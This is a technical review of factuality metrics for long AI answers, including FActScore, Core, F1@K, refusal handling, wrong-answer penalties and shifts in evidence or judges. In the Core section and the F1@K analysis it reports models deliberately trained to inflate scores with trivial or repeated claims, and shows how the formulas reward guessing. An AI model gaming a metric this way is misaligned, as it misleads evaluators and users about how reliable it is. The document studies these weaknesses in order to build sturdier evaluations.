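The condition on the right removes repeats. Two paraphrases imply each other, so Core can keep only one of them. Core also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from their source sentences, because extractors sometimes distort the text.

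The weights measure how informative a claim is. The user supplies a set $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A language model then estimates how likely the claim $c$ is, given each of them:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\,[-\log P(c \mid h)].$$

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core drops claims that follow directly from obvious statements.

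To test this, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write bad biographies on purpose.

| Biographies by Mistral 7B | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trained to state the obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |

Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 82.2% after being trained to state the obvious, and Core cut this to 0.7%. Another test inserted errors into normal biographies, then padded them with obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals under plain FActScore, but never with Core.

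Core has a drawback that the study doesn't measure. When one claim implies another, it tends to keep the more specific one. Suppose an extractor produces four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was a pilot, that he was a command module pilot, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was this in 1969. Core keeps only the last. If the model had written 1968 instead, the full list would score 75% and Core's list 0%. One wrong date would remove the credit for three true claims, which partial credit is meant to prevent.

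Repeats make much less difference in text that nobody wrote to exploit the score. Wanner and colleagues applied Core to their biographies and got these averages:

| Method | Claims | Score (%) | Claims after Core | Score after Core (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Split, then restore context | 43.5 | 46.0 | 20.9 | 43.5 |
| Restore context, then split | 45.5 | 44.6 | 24.1 | 40.9 |

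Core removed about half of the claims, but the score fell by only 0.7 to 3.7 points, so the removed claims were evidently only slightly more likely to be supported than the rest. The score fell most when the context came first, because the extractor added the same background to several sentences and turned it into a new claim each time. Core left in some of these repeats, such as several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

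Removing repeated claims matters most when a model has been trained to raise its factuality score, or when the number of supported claims affects the result. It changes the score only slightly for ordinary text scored on precision alone.

### Claims that don't answer the question

A claim can be true and informative but still be of no use to the person who asked. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, one version of Llama trained with FactGRPO described the Shaolin Temple in China. The evidence supported most of its claims, so the answer scored 0.84 out of 1 on the factuality part of the training reward.

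Answers that contain supported but off-topic claims are common. For each of the five versions of Llama that answer at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one such claim. Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter, in which a language model decides whether each claim addresses the prompt. With the filter, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions from a set called Alpaca-Fact.

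| Version | Precision on general questions (%) | With relevance filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FLAME | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| Base model | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FactAlign | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 58.2 | 47.1 |

The filter moved FactGRPO from first place to joint last, although none of the trained versions in the table differed significantly from the base model with or without it. On biographies, the filter had instead raised FactGRPO from below the base model to above it.

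The filter removes too many relevant claims. In the audit of 300 claims, the two annotators gave the same relevance label to 224. Among these, they judged 99% of the claims the filter had kept to be relevant, but also 45% of those it had removed. The annotators had to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so a more generous reader would probably have judged even more of the removed claims relevant.

The measured falls are therefore upper bounds. If 45% of the loss came from wrongly removed claims, the base model's fall on general questions would shrink from about 13 points to about seven. This estimate is rough because the audit deliberately included equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims.

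Whether a claim is relevant can also depend on whether another claim is true. In one sentence of a biography, the singer Ylona Garcia was credited with appearing in three television shows, but Wikipedia supported only her appearance in ASAP. The annotators accepted the claim "ASAP is a TV show". For the other two shows, they labelled the claims describing the show irrelevant and the claims about her role unsupported. Of the sentence's eight claims, four were supported, two were unsupported and two were irrelevant, so it scores 50% if irrelevant claims are counted and 67% if they aren't.

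### The same answer, extracted twice

The list of extracted claims can change between runs, even with the same extractor and instructions. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

This may be less serious than it sounds, because a single changed claim makes two lists different. If each answer has 27 claims and each claim has an independent 3% chance of changing, only 44% of the lists will match. The study doesn't give the share of individual claims that changed.

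Small changes in the claims and verdicts can add up to a score difference that looks like progress. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts in their test of FactAlign, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to +5. FactAlign's 2.7-point gain over its original model was more convincing because they scored both models on 190 prompts in the same session.

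Extracting the claims only once avoids the problem when comparing evidence sources. Two models produce different texts, so their claims have to be extracted separately, and it helps to do this several times and average the scores.

### When the verifier matters more

Two studies from 2026 tested whether it is better to improve how sentences are split into claims or how those claims are verified. *ElementCheck*'s evaluator decides whether to split a sentence by building a graph of the people, places, dates and other items in it and connecting those that the sentence links. It splits the sentence if the graph has disconnected parts or if two items are more than three steps apart, and otherwise checks the sentence as a whole.

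ElementCheck, which leaves most sentences whole, was about as accurate as VeriScore, which splits every sentence, when the only labels were supported and unsupported. On 2,468 sentences that three evaluators had all judged, their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 73.8% and 74.4% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. ElementCheck did better when the two also had to separate contradicted sentences from undecided ones, with 57.1% against 51.8%.

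The evaluator's choice of sentences to split also made little difference. In a test that split 37% of the sentences, choosing them with the graph gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, while choosing them by length, by the number of items or at random gave 65.1% to 65.7%. Changing only the verifier affected the results more than changing only the model that drew the graphs.

*MedSNIP* tests grouping claims instead of splitting them. Iqbal and colleagues started with 5,755 claims from medical answers, which physicians had labelled true or false, and had annotators combine them into 2,524 groups. Grouping keeps the links between claims, which are lost when a sentence is split. For example, "She has a fever because she took the drug" can become "She has a fever" and "She took the drug", and both may be true even if an infection caused the fever.

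The verifiers in this test worked from memory, without search. The scores below combine the share of false statements that a verifier caught with the share of its "false" verdicts that were right. A perfect verifier would score 1.

| Verifier | Separate claims | Groups made by people | Groups made by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
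| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

GPT-5.4 did better with grouped claims than with separate ones, whether people or a model had made the groups. The weaker verifiers did worse with the model-made groups than with separate claims. Where a group combined several claims, rewriting each claim to stand alone achieved only 26% of the gain, so some of the benefit came from clearer wording but most came from the grouping itself.

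Iqbal and colleagues then tested six models as both splitters and verifiers, in every combination. Average scores varied by 0.113 between verifiers but by only 0.019 between splitters. Splitting matters least when the text is already short. In HealthFC, where 98% of the claims are single sentences, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the same kind of automatic grouping. Splitting matters more in long answers with chains of reasoning, provided the verifier can follow them.

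These results concern the accuracy of individual verdicts, not the final score. Improving the verifier doesn't determine whether the sentence about Pennock's medal should score 50% or 75%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the verifier first, but use the same extractor and rules for every model in a comparison.

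## How counts become a score

Once every claim has a label, an evaluator turns the counts into one number. The choice of formula can move a score by 20 points or more and change which model ranks first.

### Declined prompts and irrelevant claims

FActScore leaves out prompts that a system declined and keeps irrelevant claims in the total. Other counting rules give different scores for the 2023 human-labelled biographies, even with the same labels.

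| Rule | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined prompts count as zero | 42.3 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| As published | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Without declined prompts or irrelevant claims | about 49.5 | about 64.5 | about 85.4 |

The first row is the supported share that Min and colleagues reported. The last row is approximate because it is one average share divided by another.

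PerplexityAI comes first under all three scoring rules, but its lead over ChatGPT ranges from 13 to 21 points. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls from 16 points in the published scores to 8 when declined prompts count as zero, because ChatGPT declined one prompt in seven and InstructGPT declined almost none.

When models' scores are closer together, their ranking can change. Min (2023) released FActScore's code with automatic scores for 12 models on 500 further biographies. The models included Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B, two small open models from early 2023.

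| Measure | Vicuna 13B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (%) | 76.6 | 100.0 |
| FActScore | 46.6 | 39.7 |
| FActScore with declined prompts as zero | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| Claims per answer | 50.9 | 17.4 |
| Supported claims per prompt (rough) | 18 | 7 |

Vicuna leads by seven points on the prompts it answered but trails by four on all 500. The same reversal occurs with the second verifier that Min used. Yet Vicuna produced more than twice as many supported claims per prompt, even counting the prompts it refused.

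Counting a refusal as zero gives "I don't know" the same score as a biography in which every claim is invented. This suits a reader who needs an answer to every question. If refusals are left out, a model is scored only on the questions it answers, so its refusals determine which questions count. That suits a reader who can look elsewhere when the model declines.

Either way, the evaluator has to recognise refusals, and FActScore's code checks for them only if the user turns this on. Its general-purpose detector flags any answer that starts with "I'm sorry" or contains the words "provide more". One of the Llama versions that Amatya and colleagues tested began a biography of Kubota Beisen with "I'm not familiar with" and then discussed Japanese art. The detector would probably count this as an answer, but it would discard a genuine biography that said a politician had promised to "provide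 more housing". Min advises users to write a detector for their own model.

### Averages over answers and over claims

FActScore calculates precision for each answer and then averages over answers. Pooling the claims from all answers can give a very different result. If the evidence supports 2 of 2 claims in one answer and 10 of 20 in another, the mean precision is 75% and the pooled precision is 54.5%.

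The gap between the two averages depends on whether long answers are more or less precise than short ones. If $n$ is the number of claims in an answer and $f$ its precision, then

$$\text{pooled precision} = \bar f + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, f)}{\bar n},$$

where the bars mark means over the answers. The covariance is negative when long answers tend to be less precise, as in this example, where it lowers the result from 0.75 to $0.75 - 2.25/11 = 0.545$.

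In real biographies it can be positive, since a model often writes more about people it has more information about. Amatya and colleagues reported mean precision, but we can also calculate the pooled figures using their average claim counts. FAITH is missing from this table because its answers contain less than one claim on average.

| Version | Mean precision (%) | Pooled precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
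| Base model | 35.1 | 43.5 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 43.2 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 39.8 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 45.1 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 37.9 |

FLAME moves from fourth place by the mean to first by the pooled figure. Its pooled lead over the base model is less than two points and nobody has tested it for significance, so the change in rank is not evidence that FLAME works. But the ranking of these versions does depend on the choice between the mean and the pooled figure, which few readers would notice. Part of the gap between the columns comes from answers with no claims, which count as zero in the mean and don't affect the pooled figure.

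One paper can contain both averages. In their separate test of FactAlign's released model, Amatya and colleagues report a precision of 73.0%. This exactly equals the average number of supported claims divided by the average number of supported and unsupported claims combined, so it appears to be a pooled figure.

The mean measures how reliable a typical answer is, and pooled precision how reliable a randomly chosen claim is. A few very long answers can dominate pooled precision, which is a good reason to prefer the mean for comparing chatbots. Pooling seems more natural for a machine-written encyclopedia, where readers may land on any sentence.

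### Longer answers are less precise

With either average, a model can usually raise its precision by stopping early. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The added text is more precise than the falling average might suggest. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the longer biography includes the shorter one's claims, the second hundred words have a precision of about 90% (2 × 92.2 − 94.5). The same calculation gives a precision of about 89% for the remaining 300 words.

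Min and colleagues had found that claims near the end of a biography are less reliable. They suggested that this happens because models state the best-known facts first and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one, so the early error had little effect on later claims. The amount of text already written made no clear difference either. But precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it was running out of facts it could state reliably.

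Two models may therefore differ by four points in precision only because one of them writes more. The effect could be larger for weaker models, which would run out of familiar facts sooner, but Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o.

As a partial remedy, FActScore's released code by default lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, or roughly two sentences. The formula in the original study has no such penalty. The program returns the score with and without the penalty, and users can turn it off by setting the parameter gamma to zero. Two laboratories can therefore report different FActScores for the same labels if one uses the formula and the other uses the default settings. Min expects the penalty to leave most rankings unchanged because it matters only for systems that habitually write very little. The penalty does not adjust for the difference in length between a 100-word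 answer and a 500-word one.

### How F1@K rewards longer answers

F1@K accounts for length by giving credit for the number of supported claims. If the evidence supports $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $P = S/T$ and its recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, which reaches its maximum once the answer has $K$ supported claims. Unlike ordinary recall, this measure ignores which facts the answer should have contained, so an answer consisting of $K$ trivial but supported claims gets a perfect score.

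F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which lies closer to the lower of them. If $S$ is at most $K$, this simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{S}{T} \cdot \frac{S}{K}}{\frac{S}{T} + \frac{S}{K}} = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

If $S$ is larger than $K$, recall is 1 and the result is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+S}.$$

Song and colleagues set the score to zero when an answer has no supported claims, and they average over answers rather than pooling.

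The simplified form shows when it pays to add a doubtful claim. Suppose the evidence would support the new claim with probability $p$, and the answer still has fewer than $K$ supported claims. The expected score after adding it is $(2S+2p)/(T+K+1)$. This is higher than the old score whenever

$$p > \frac{S}{T+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}.$$

Under F1@K, a model therefore raises its expected score by adding any claim whose chance of support is more than half the answer's current score. For example, an answer with 12 claims, 10 of them supported, scores 0.625 when $K$ is 20, so adding a claim with a 32% chance of support raises the expected score. Under plain precision, the chance would have to exceed 83%. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, the threshold for F1@K also rises to about the answer's precision.

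Training a model to maximise F1@K with a high $K$ therefore rewards it for guessing, while training on precision alone rewards it for withholding claims.

### The choice of K

Here is how two answers compare at two values of $K$:

| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 claims, 10 supported | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.625 |
| 30 claims, 18 supported | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The short answer scores higher at $K = 10$ and lower at $K = 20$, and the ranking switches just below 15. The right $K$ depends on how much detail the person who asked wanted, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

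Song and colleagues set $K$ for each type of prompt to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers. This bases $K$ on what models write, but it also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the study. If researchers added several wordy models and $K$ rose from 10 to 20, the two answers in the table would swap ranks. An extractor that splits sentences into more claims would also raise the median.

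Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same biographies using the values of $K$ that different groups of models had produced. The lowest $K$ was 5, from a group that included several FAITH variants with very short answers, and the highest was 29, from a single model scored alone.

| Version | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
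| Base model | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.350 | 0.311 |

The base model's score drops 11 points from the first column to the last, far more than the gap between any two versions in the same column. The versions rank in the same order in every column, probably because their answers contain similar numbers of claims. The significance of a difference changes more easily. With $K$ at 20 and irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO was 1.7 points ahead of the base model, the only significant gain by a version that writes full answers. Adding a new run to the group raised the median to 23, and the gain was no longer significant.

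Papers also define $K$ differently. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) set it to the median number of *supported* claims and say this follows the VeriScore implementation, although the VeriScore paper refers to extracted claims. The base model's biographies average 27.6 claims, of which the web supports 12.0, so $K$ would be very roughly 28 if it counted extracted claims and 12 if it counted supported ones. In the table, lowering $K$ from 29 to 14 adds seven points. Under the supported-claims definition, about half of all answers automatically get full recall.

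When $K$ is very high, F1@K measures little besides the number of supported claims. FactAlign's developers used a $K$ of 100, but the FactAlign model's answers scored by Amatya and colleagues averaged about 45 claims, so an answer of that length would get only 0.62 even if every claim were supported. Compared with the original model's answers, FactAlign's had 1.9 more supported claims and 2.7 fewer unsupported ones. When the formula is applied to these averages, the extra supported claims account for about two points of the gain in score, and the removal of unsupported claims accounts for less than one. A reader who cares most about false statements would probably have given more weight to the drop in unsupported claims.

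It is better to fix $K$ before the test, based on how much detail the prompts call for, and to keep it when new models are added. Publishing scores at two or three values of $K$ requires no extra labeling and shows whether a model's lead depends on $K$.

### Answers with no claims

An answer without claims has no precision, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero. This put FAITH last on the general questions of Alpaca-Fact, at 10.1%. Leaving those answers out raises its precision to 78.1%, above the 62.4% of the next-best version.

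Together, the two figures imply that only about 13% of FAITH's answers, or roughly 32 of 248, contained any claims. FAITH was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. The 78.1% figure is accurate for those 32 answers but can't be used to describe the model.

Zero is the more sensible score for a response with no checkable claims when the prompt asks for facts, since the reader received none. It would be unfair for prompts that ask for a poem or an opinion, because a good answer may contain no checkable claims. The evaluator can avoid the problem by removing those prompts before the test.

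The same rule can decide whether teaching a model to decline looks like progress. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3 14B, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers. One version learned to decline when it was likely to be wrong. Another, their own method, learned to mark its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable ones. These are averages over five sets of prompts:

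| Version | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1@K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Declines when unsure | 47.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Leaves out unreliable steps | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the second version's poor result to a loss of helpfulness. But its precision also fell, by 15 points, almost certainly because the declined prompts counted as zero. If only its answers were scored, a model that declines its weakest cases should become more precise. FActScore's formula would have left out the declined prompts, and this version might then have beaten the original.

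The third version also leaves out low-confidence content, but it does so one statement at a time. Its answers were 61% shorter than the original model's, yet recall fell by only one point. The cap on recall probably limited the drop, because an answer with more than $K$ supported claims can lose the surplus without lowering its recall.

### What a wrong answer costs

Scoring a short-answer test requires weighing refusals against errors. KnowRL reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, measured only over attempted questions, more than doubled after training. Amatya and colleagues repeated the test with the released model on 500 questions and found the same pattern.

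| Result on 500 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Correct among attempted (%) | 2.00 | 5.71 |
| Correct among all (%) | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The trained model gave seven fewer correct answers and 407 fewer wrong ones. Many users would welcome that trade, but the rise from 2.00% to 5.71% in the share of attempted answers that were correct doesn't show it. The second percentage is also based on 35 attempts, so one more correct answer among them would have raised it to 8.6%.

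For their main comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained all five methods on the same Llama model and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Version | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among attempted (%) | Correct minus wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 8.9 | −48.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | −90.2 |
| Base model | 3.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 | −12.0 |
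| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 21.5 | −8.5 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 17.1 | −12.3 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 18.0 | −11.4 |

FactGRPO gives the most correct answers but ranks fifth in both columns on the right. FLAME ranks first in those columns because it declines to answer more often, although it gives slightly fewer correct answers than the base model.

SimpleQA's combined figure is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. With $c$ correct answers, $N$ questions and $A$ attempts, it equals $2c/(N+A)$. This is the formula for F1@K with the number of questions in place of $K$, so it creates the same incentive to guess. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. FactGRPO has the highest combined figure, 6.6%, and even there a guess with one chance in 25 of being right would raise the expected score.

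A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and a refusal earns nothing, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected value of $p - \lambda(1-p)$. It pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of two, only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. KnowRL's training reward works like a penalty of two, since it gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model that gets one SimpleQA question in 50 right scores highest by declining nearly all of them. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs with this reward ended with refusal rates of 97% or more. A fifth run,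 which followed the published recipe in full, stayed near 0.2% on the training questions, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

*AA-Omniscience* uses a one-point penalty, on the grounds that tests rewarding guesses help hallucination persist. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), ranks models by three measures, and a different model leads on each.

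| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score (correct minus wrong) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy over all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. These definitions give rough counts for the first two models. Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 correct answers and five wrong ones.

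Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude gives nine more correct answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones, so the models tie when the penalty is about 0.54 points. Claude scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and Gemini does if it is larger. Someone collecting ideas to check later might set the penalty near zero, while a pharmacist looking up doses would set it far above one point. Each of them can calculate the score they need if evaluators publish the numbers of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers.

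The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself, because it can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 50. Its rate is 10 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the declined questions, the rate doubles to 10 out of 30, or 33%, although it makes no new errors.

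The choice of weights also affects broader rankings. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's general index, and the share of non-correct responses that were not hallucinations makes up another 5%. If the percentages enter the index unchanged, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points, Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, and a model that declined every question would earn 5.

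Errors are harder to penalise in long answers, because most evaluators give the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't confirm. To penalise errors, an evaluator should first separate the two kinds of claim, then subtract points only for the contradicted ones.

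## Comparing models when the evidence has changed

Developers often compare a new model's score with one that an older model got months earlier. Since then, editors have changed Wikipedia, the search engine returns different pages, and the company behind the verifier may have updated it. A higher score may come from the new model, the new evidence or both.

### Four scores instead of two

When both the model and the evidence have changed, an evaluator can separate their effects on the score by keeping the old model's answers and checking both models' answers against both sets of evidence. Suppose an old model scored 70 against a January 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and a new model scores 76 against a November 2026 copy. The evaluator would also score the old model's answers against the 2026 copy and the new model's answers against the 2025 copy.

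| | January 2025 copy | November 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 74 |
| New model | 71 | 76 |

The total gain is six points. If we change the evidence first, the old model's score rises from 70 to 74, and switching to the new model then adds two points. If we change the model first, the score rises from 70 to 71, and the new evidence then adds five. The evidence therefore accounts for four or five of the six points, depending on which we change first.

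In symbols, let $q_{ab}$ be the score of model $a$ on evidence $b$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Then

$$q_{11}-q_{00} = \underbrace{(q_{01}-q_{00})}_{\text{evidence: }4} + \underbrace{(q_{11}-q_{01})}_{\text{model: }2} = \underbrace{(q_{10}-q_{00})}_{\text{model: }1} + \underbrace{(q_{11}-q_{10})}_{\text{evidence: }5}.$$

Neither order is the right one. Averaging the two attributes 4.5 points of the gain to the evidence and 1.5 to the model. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Deciding which model is better doesn't require dividing the gain, because the new model scores higher on both sets of evidence, by one point on the old and two on the new.

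The interaction is the one-point difference between those leads. If each copy covered both models' claims equally well, the new copy would raise both scores in about the same proportion, and the new model would go from 71 to about 75.1. Its actual score is 76, so the new copy may have added more of the missing evidence for the new model's claims, perhaps because that model writes more about 2025, though a single point could also be noise.

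If the verifier has changed too, there are eight combinations of old and new model, evidence and verifier, and six possible orders in which to switch them. Using the same verifier throughout is much simpler.

### Replacing the evidence in a fact-checking test

Chen and Li used this method on tests of automatic fact-checking in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026). Their main test was FEVEROUS, a set of claims that annotators had labelled and matched with sentences and table cells from Wikipedia. They compared the evidence found by two systems, DCUF and its successor UnifEE. Four small trained classifiers judged 7,890 claims twice, once with each system's evidence.

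A claim earns credit only if the classifier's verdict is right and the submitted evidence contains a complete set of the passages the annotators required. Chen and Li had saved both the verdicts and the evidence, so they could also pair the verdicts the classifier reached from one system's evidence with the other system's evidence and score the combination.

| Evidence behind the verdicts | Score with DCUF evidence submitted | Score with UnifEE evidence submitted |
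|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE | 32.94 | 42.02 |

Switching entirely from DCUF to UnifEE raised the score by 9.61 points, mostly because the submitted evidence changed. Replacing only that evidence raised the score by 7.92 points with the DCUF verdicts and by 9.08 with the UnifEE verdicts. The change in verdicts accounted for the remaining 1.69 or 0.53 points. The share of correct verdicts rose only from 68.09% to 70.05%.

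The results may understate how much verdicts can improve with better evidence, because the classifiers were trained on DCUF's evidence and then tested on UnifEE's. The classifiers also never predicted "not enough information", so the 501 claims with that label added nothing to the score in any of the four cells.

This joint score differs from factual precision in what the tested system does. In FEVEROUS, the system judges claims written by people and submits its own evidence, so finding better evidence is a real improvement in the system. In a factuality score, the model writes the claims and the evaluator supplies the evidence, so a gain that comes from better evidence doesn't show that the model has improved.

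The missing cells are also easier to fill in for FEVEROUS, because the scorer compares the submitted passages with the annotators' list and no verifier has to read them again. For factual precision, the evaluator has to search the other evidence source and run the verifier on every claim, which costs money and adds noise. Factual precision is simpler in one way, because if the model wrote without search, its saved text stays the same whichever evidence the evaluator uses. In Chen and Li's test, new evidence could change the verdicts as well.

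The same arithmetic therefore applies to factuality scores, but the figures of 7.92 and 9.08 don't apply even to other fact-checking models. In a second study, Chen and Li gave two language models evidence ranked either by keywords or by a trained ranking model. They measured the gain from submitting the trained model's selection while keeping the verdicts fixed. On FEVEROUS, allowing 2,048 tokens of evidence instead of 256 raised this gain from 2.28 to 6.11 points for Qwen3 8B and from 2.37 to 5.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. On two other datasets the effect was smaller or unclear. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of new evidence once and subtract the same number from every later score.

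### Five training methods under one test

Evidence is only one of the things that change between evaluations. Before comparing the five training methods on one Llama model, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published gains, but could not fully reproduce any of them. In the shared tests, no method clearly beat the model it started from.

Only two gains were significant, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points in F1@K, and FAITH's gain was an artefact of its very short answers. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the base model.

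These results don't prove that the methods fail, because Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a single small model, and mostly with less computing power than the original developers used. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of the published number of steps. The study is stronger evidence of how much scores can differ between evaluations.

For example, FLAME's developers compared its biography scores with those of a standard training pipeline on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both pipelines.

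| Training | Published FActScore | Reproduced FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 |

FLAME scores higher than the standard pipeline in both columns, by 5.6 points in the original and 2.6 in the reproduction. But comparing the reproduced standard pipeline with the published FLAME score would make FLAME look almost four points worse. The two laboratories trained separate models, so the difference between the columns isn't due only to scoring.

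FactGRPO's developers reported a biography precision of 25.9% for their base model, but Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8%. Retraining can't explain the difference, because the base model is a released version of Llama that both teams could use unchanged. On general questions, the two scores were much closer, at 60.2% and 61.9%. Comparing the trained model's published biography score of 47.1% with the newly measured base score would reduce its apparent gain from 21 points to 11.

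The largest shift came from the prompts. FactAlign's developers had tested it on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers. Amatya and colleagues used a version with prompts newly generated in 2026, and scores for identical models differed by about 19 points from those on the 2024 version. In one experiment, the small Gemma model had a published F1@100 of 61.7 before training but scored 42.8 in the reproduction. After three rounds of training it scored 40.1, a loss of 2.7 points from its starting score in the reproduction. Comparing it with the published score would make the loss look like 21.6 points.

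### A different judge

Scores can also change when a different model grades the short answers. Amatya and colleagues graded the same TruthfulQA answers with GPT-4o and with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. For some versions, up to a third of the labels differed.

| Version | Correct according to GPT-4o (%) | Correct according to gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 47.1 |
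| FactAlign | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 45.9 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 18.6 |

The accuracy figures changed by much less than a third, because some label changes cancel out and a change from "incorrect" to "not attempted" doesn't affect accuracy. The open judge also left up to 58 answers ungraded, so the columns cover slightly different sets of questions.

Going from the base model under GPT-4o to FactAlign under gpt-oss-120b adds 5.3 points. The change of judge accounts for 5.0 of these and the training for 0.3, or 3.4 and 1.9, depending on which change is counted first. FactAlign is first with one judge and FLAME with the other, but both leads are too small to matter. FactGRPO and FAITH show large losses with either judge. On SimpleQA, where the correct answers are mostly short names, dates and numbers, no version's accuracy changed by more than half a point.

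Switching from web search to a Wikipedia article lowered scores by about twenty points, and changing $K$ could move them by more than ten. A training gain of 1.7 points is much smaller than either shift, so it is visible only if everything else stays the same.

### A gain that held up

FactAlign's released model improved on its base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Amatya and colleagues' initial, unpaired comparison showed a gain of 2.72 points in F1@100, but the scoring alone could have produced that gain, since two runs on the same model had differed by 1.51 points.

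In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts and the evaluator scores them with the same evidence in the same session. Compared this way, the gain was 2.68 points, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 4.15. This estimate was close to the previous one, but the gain was now unlikely to be due to chance.

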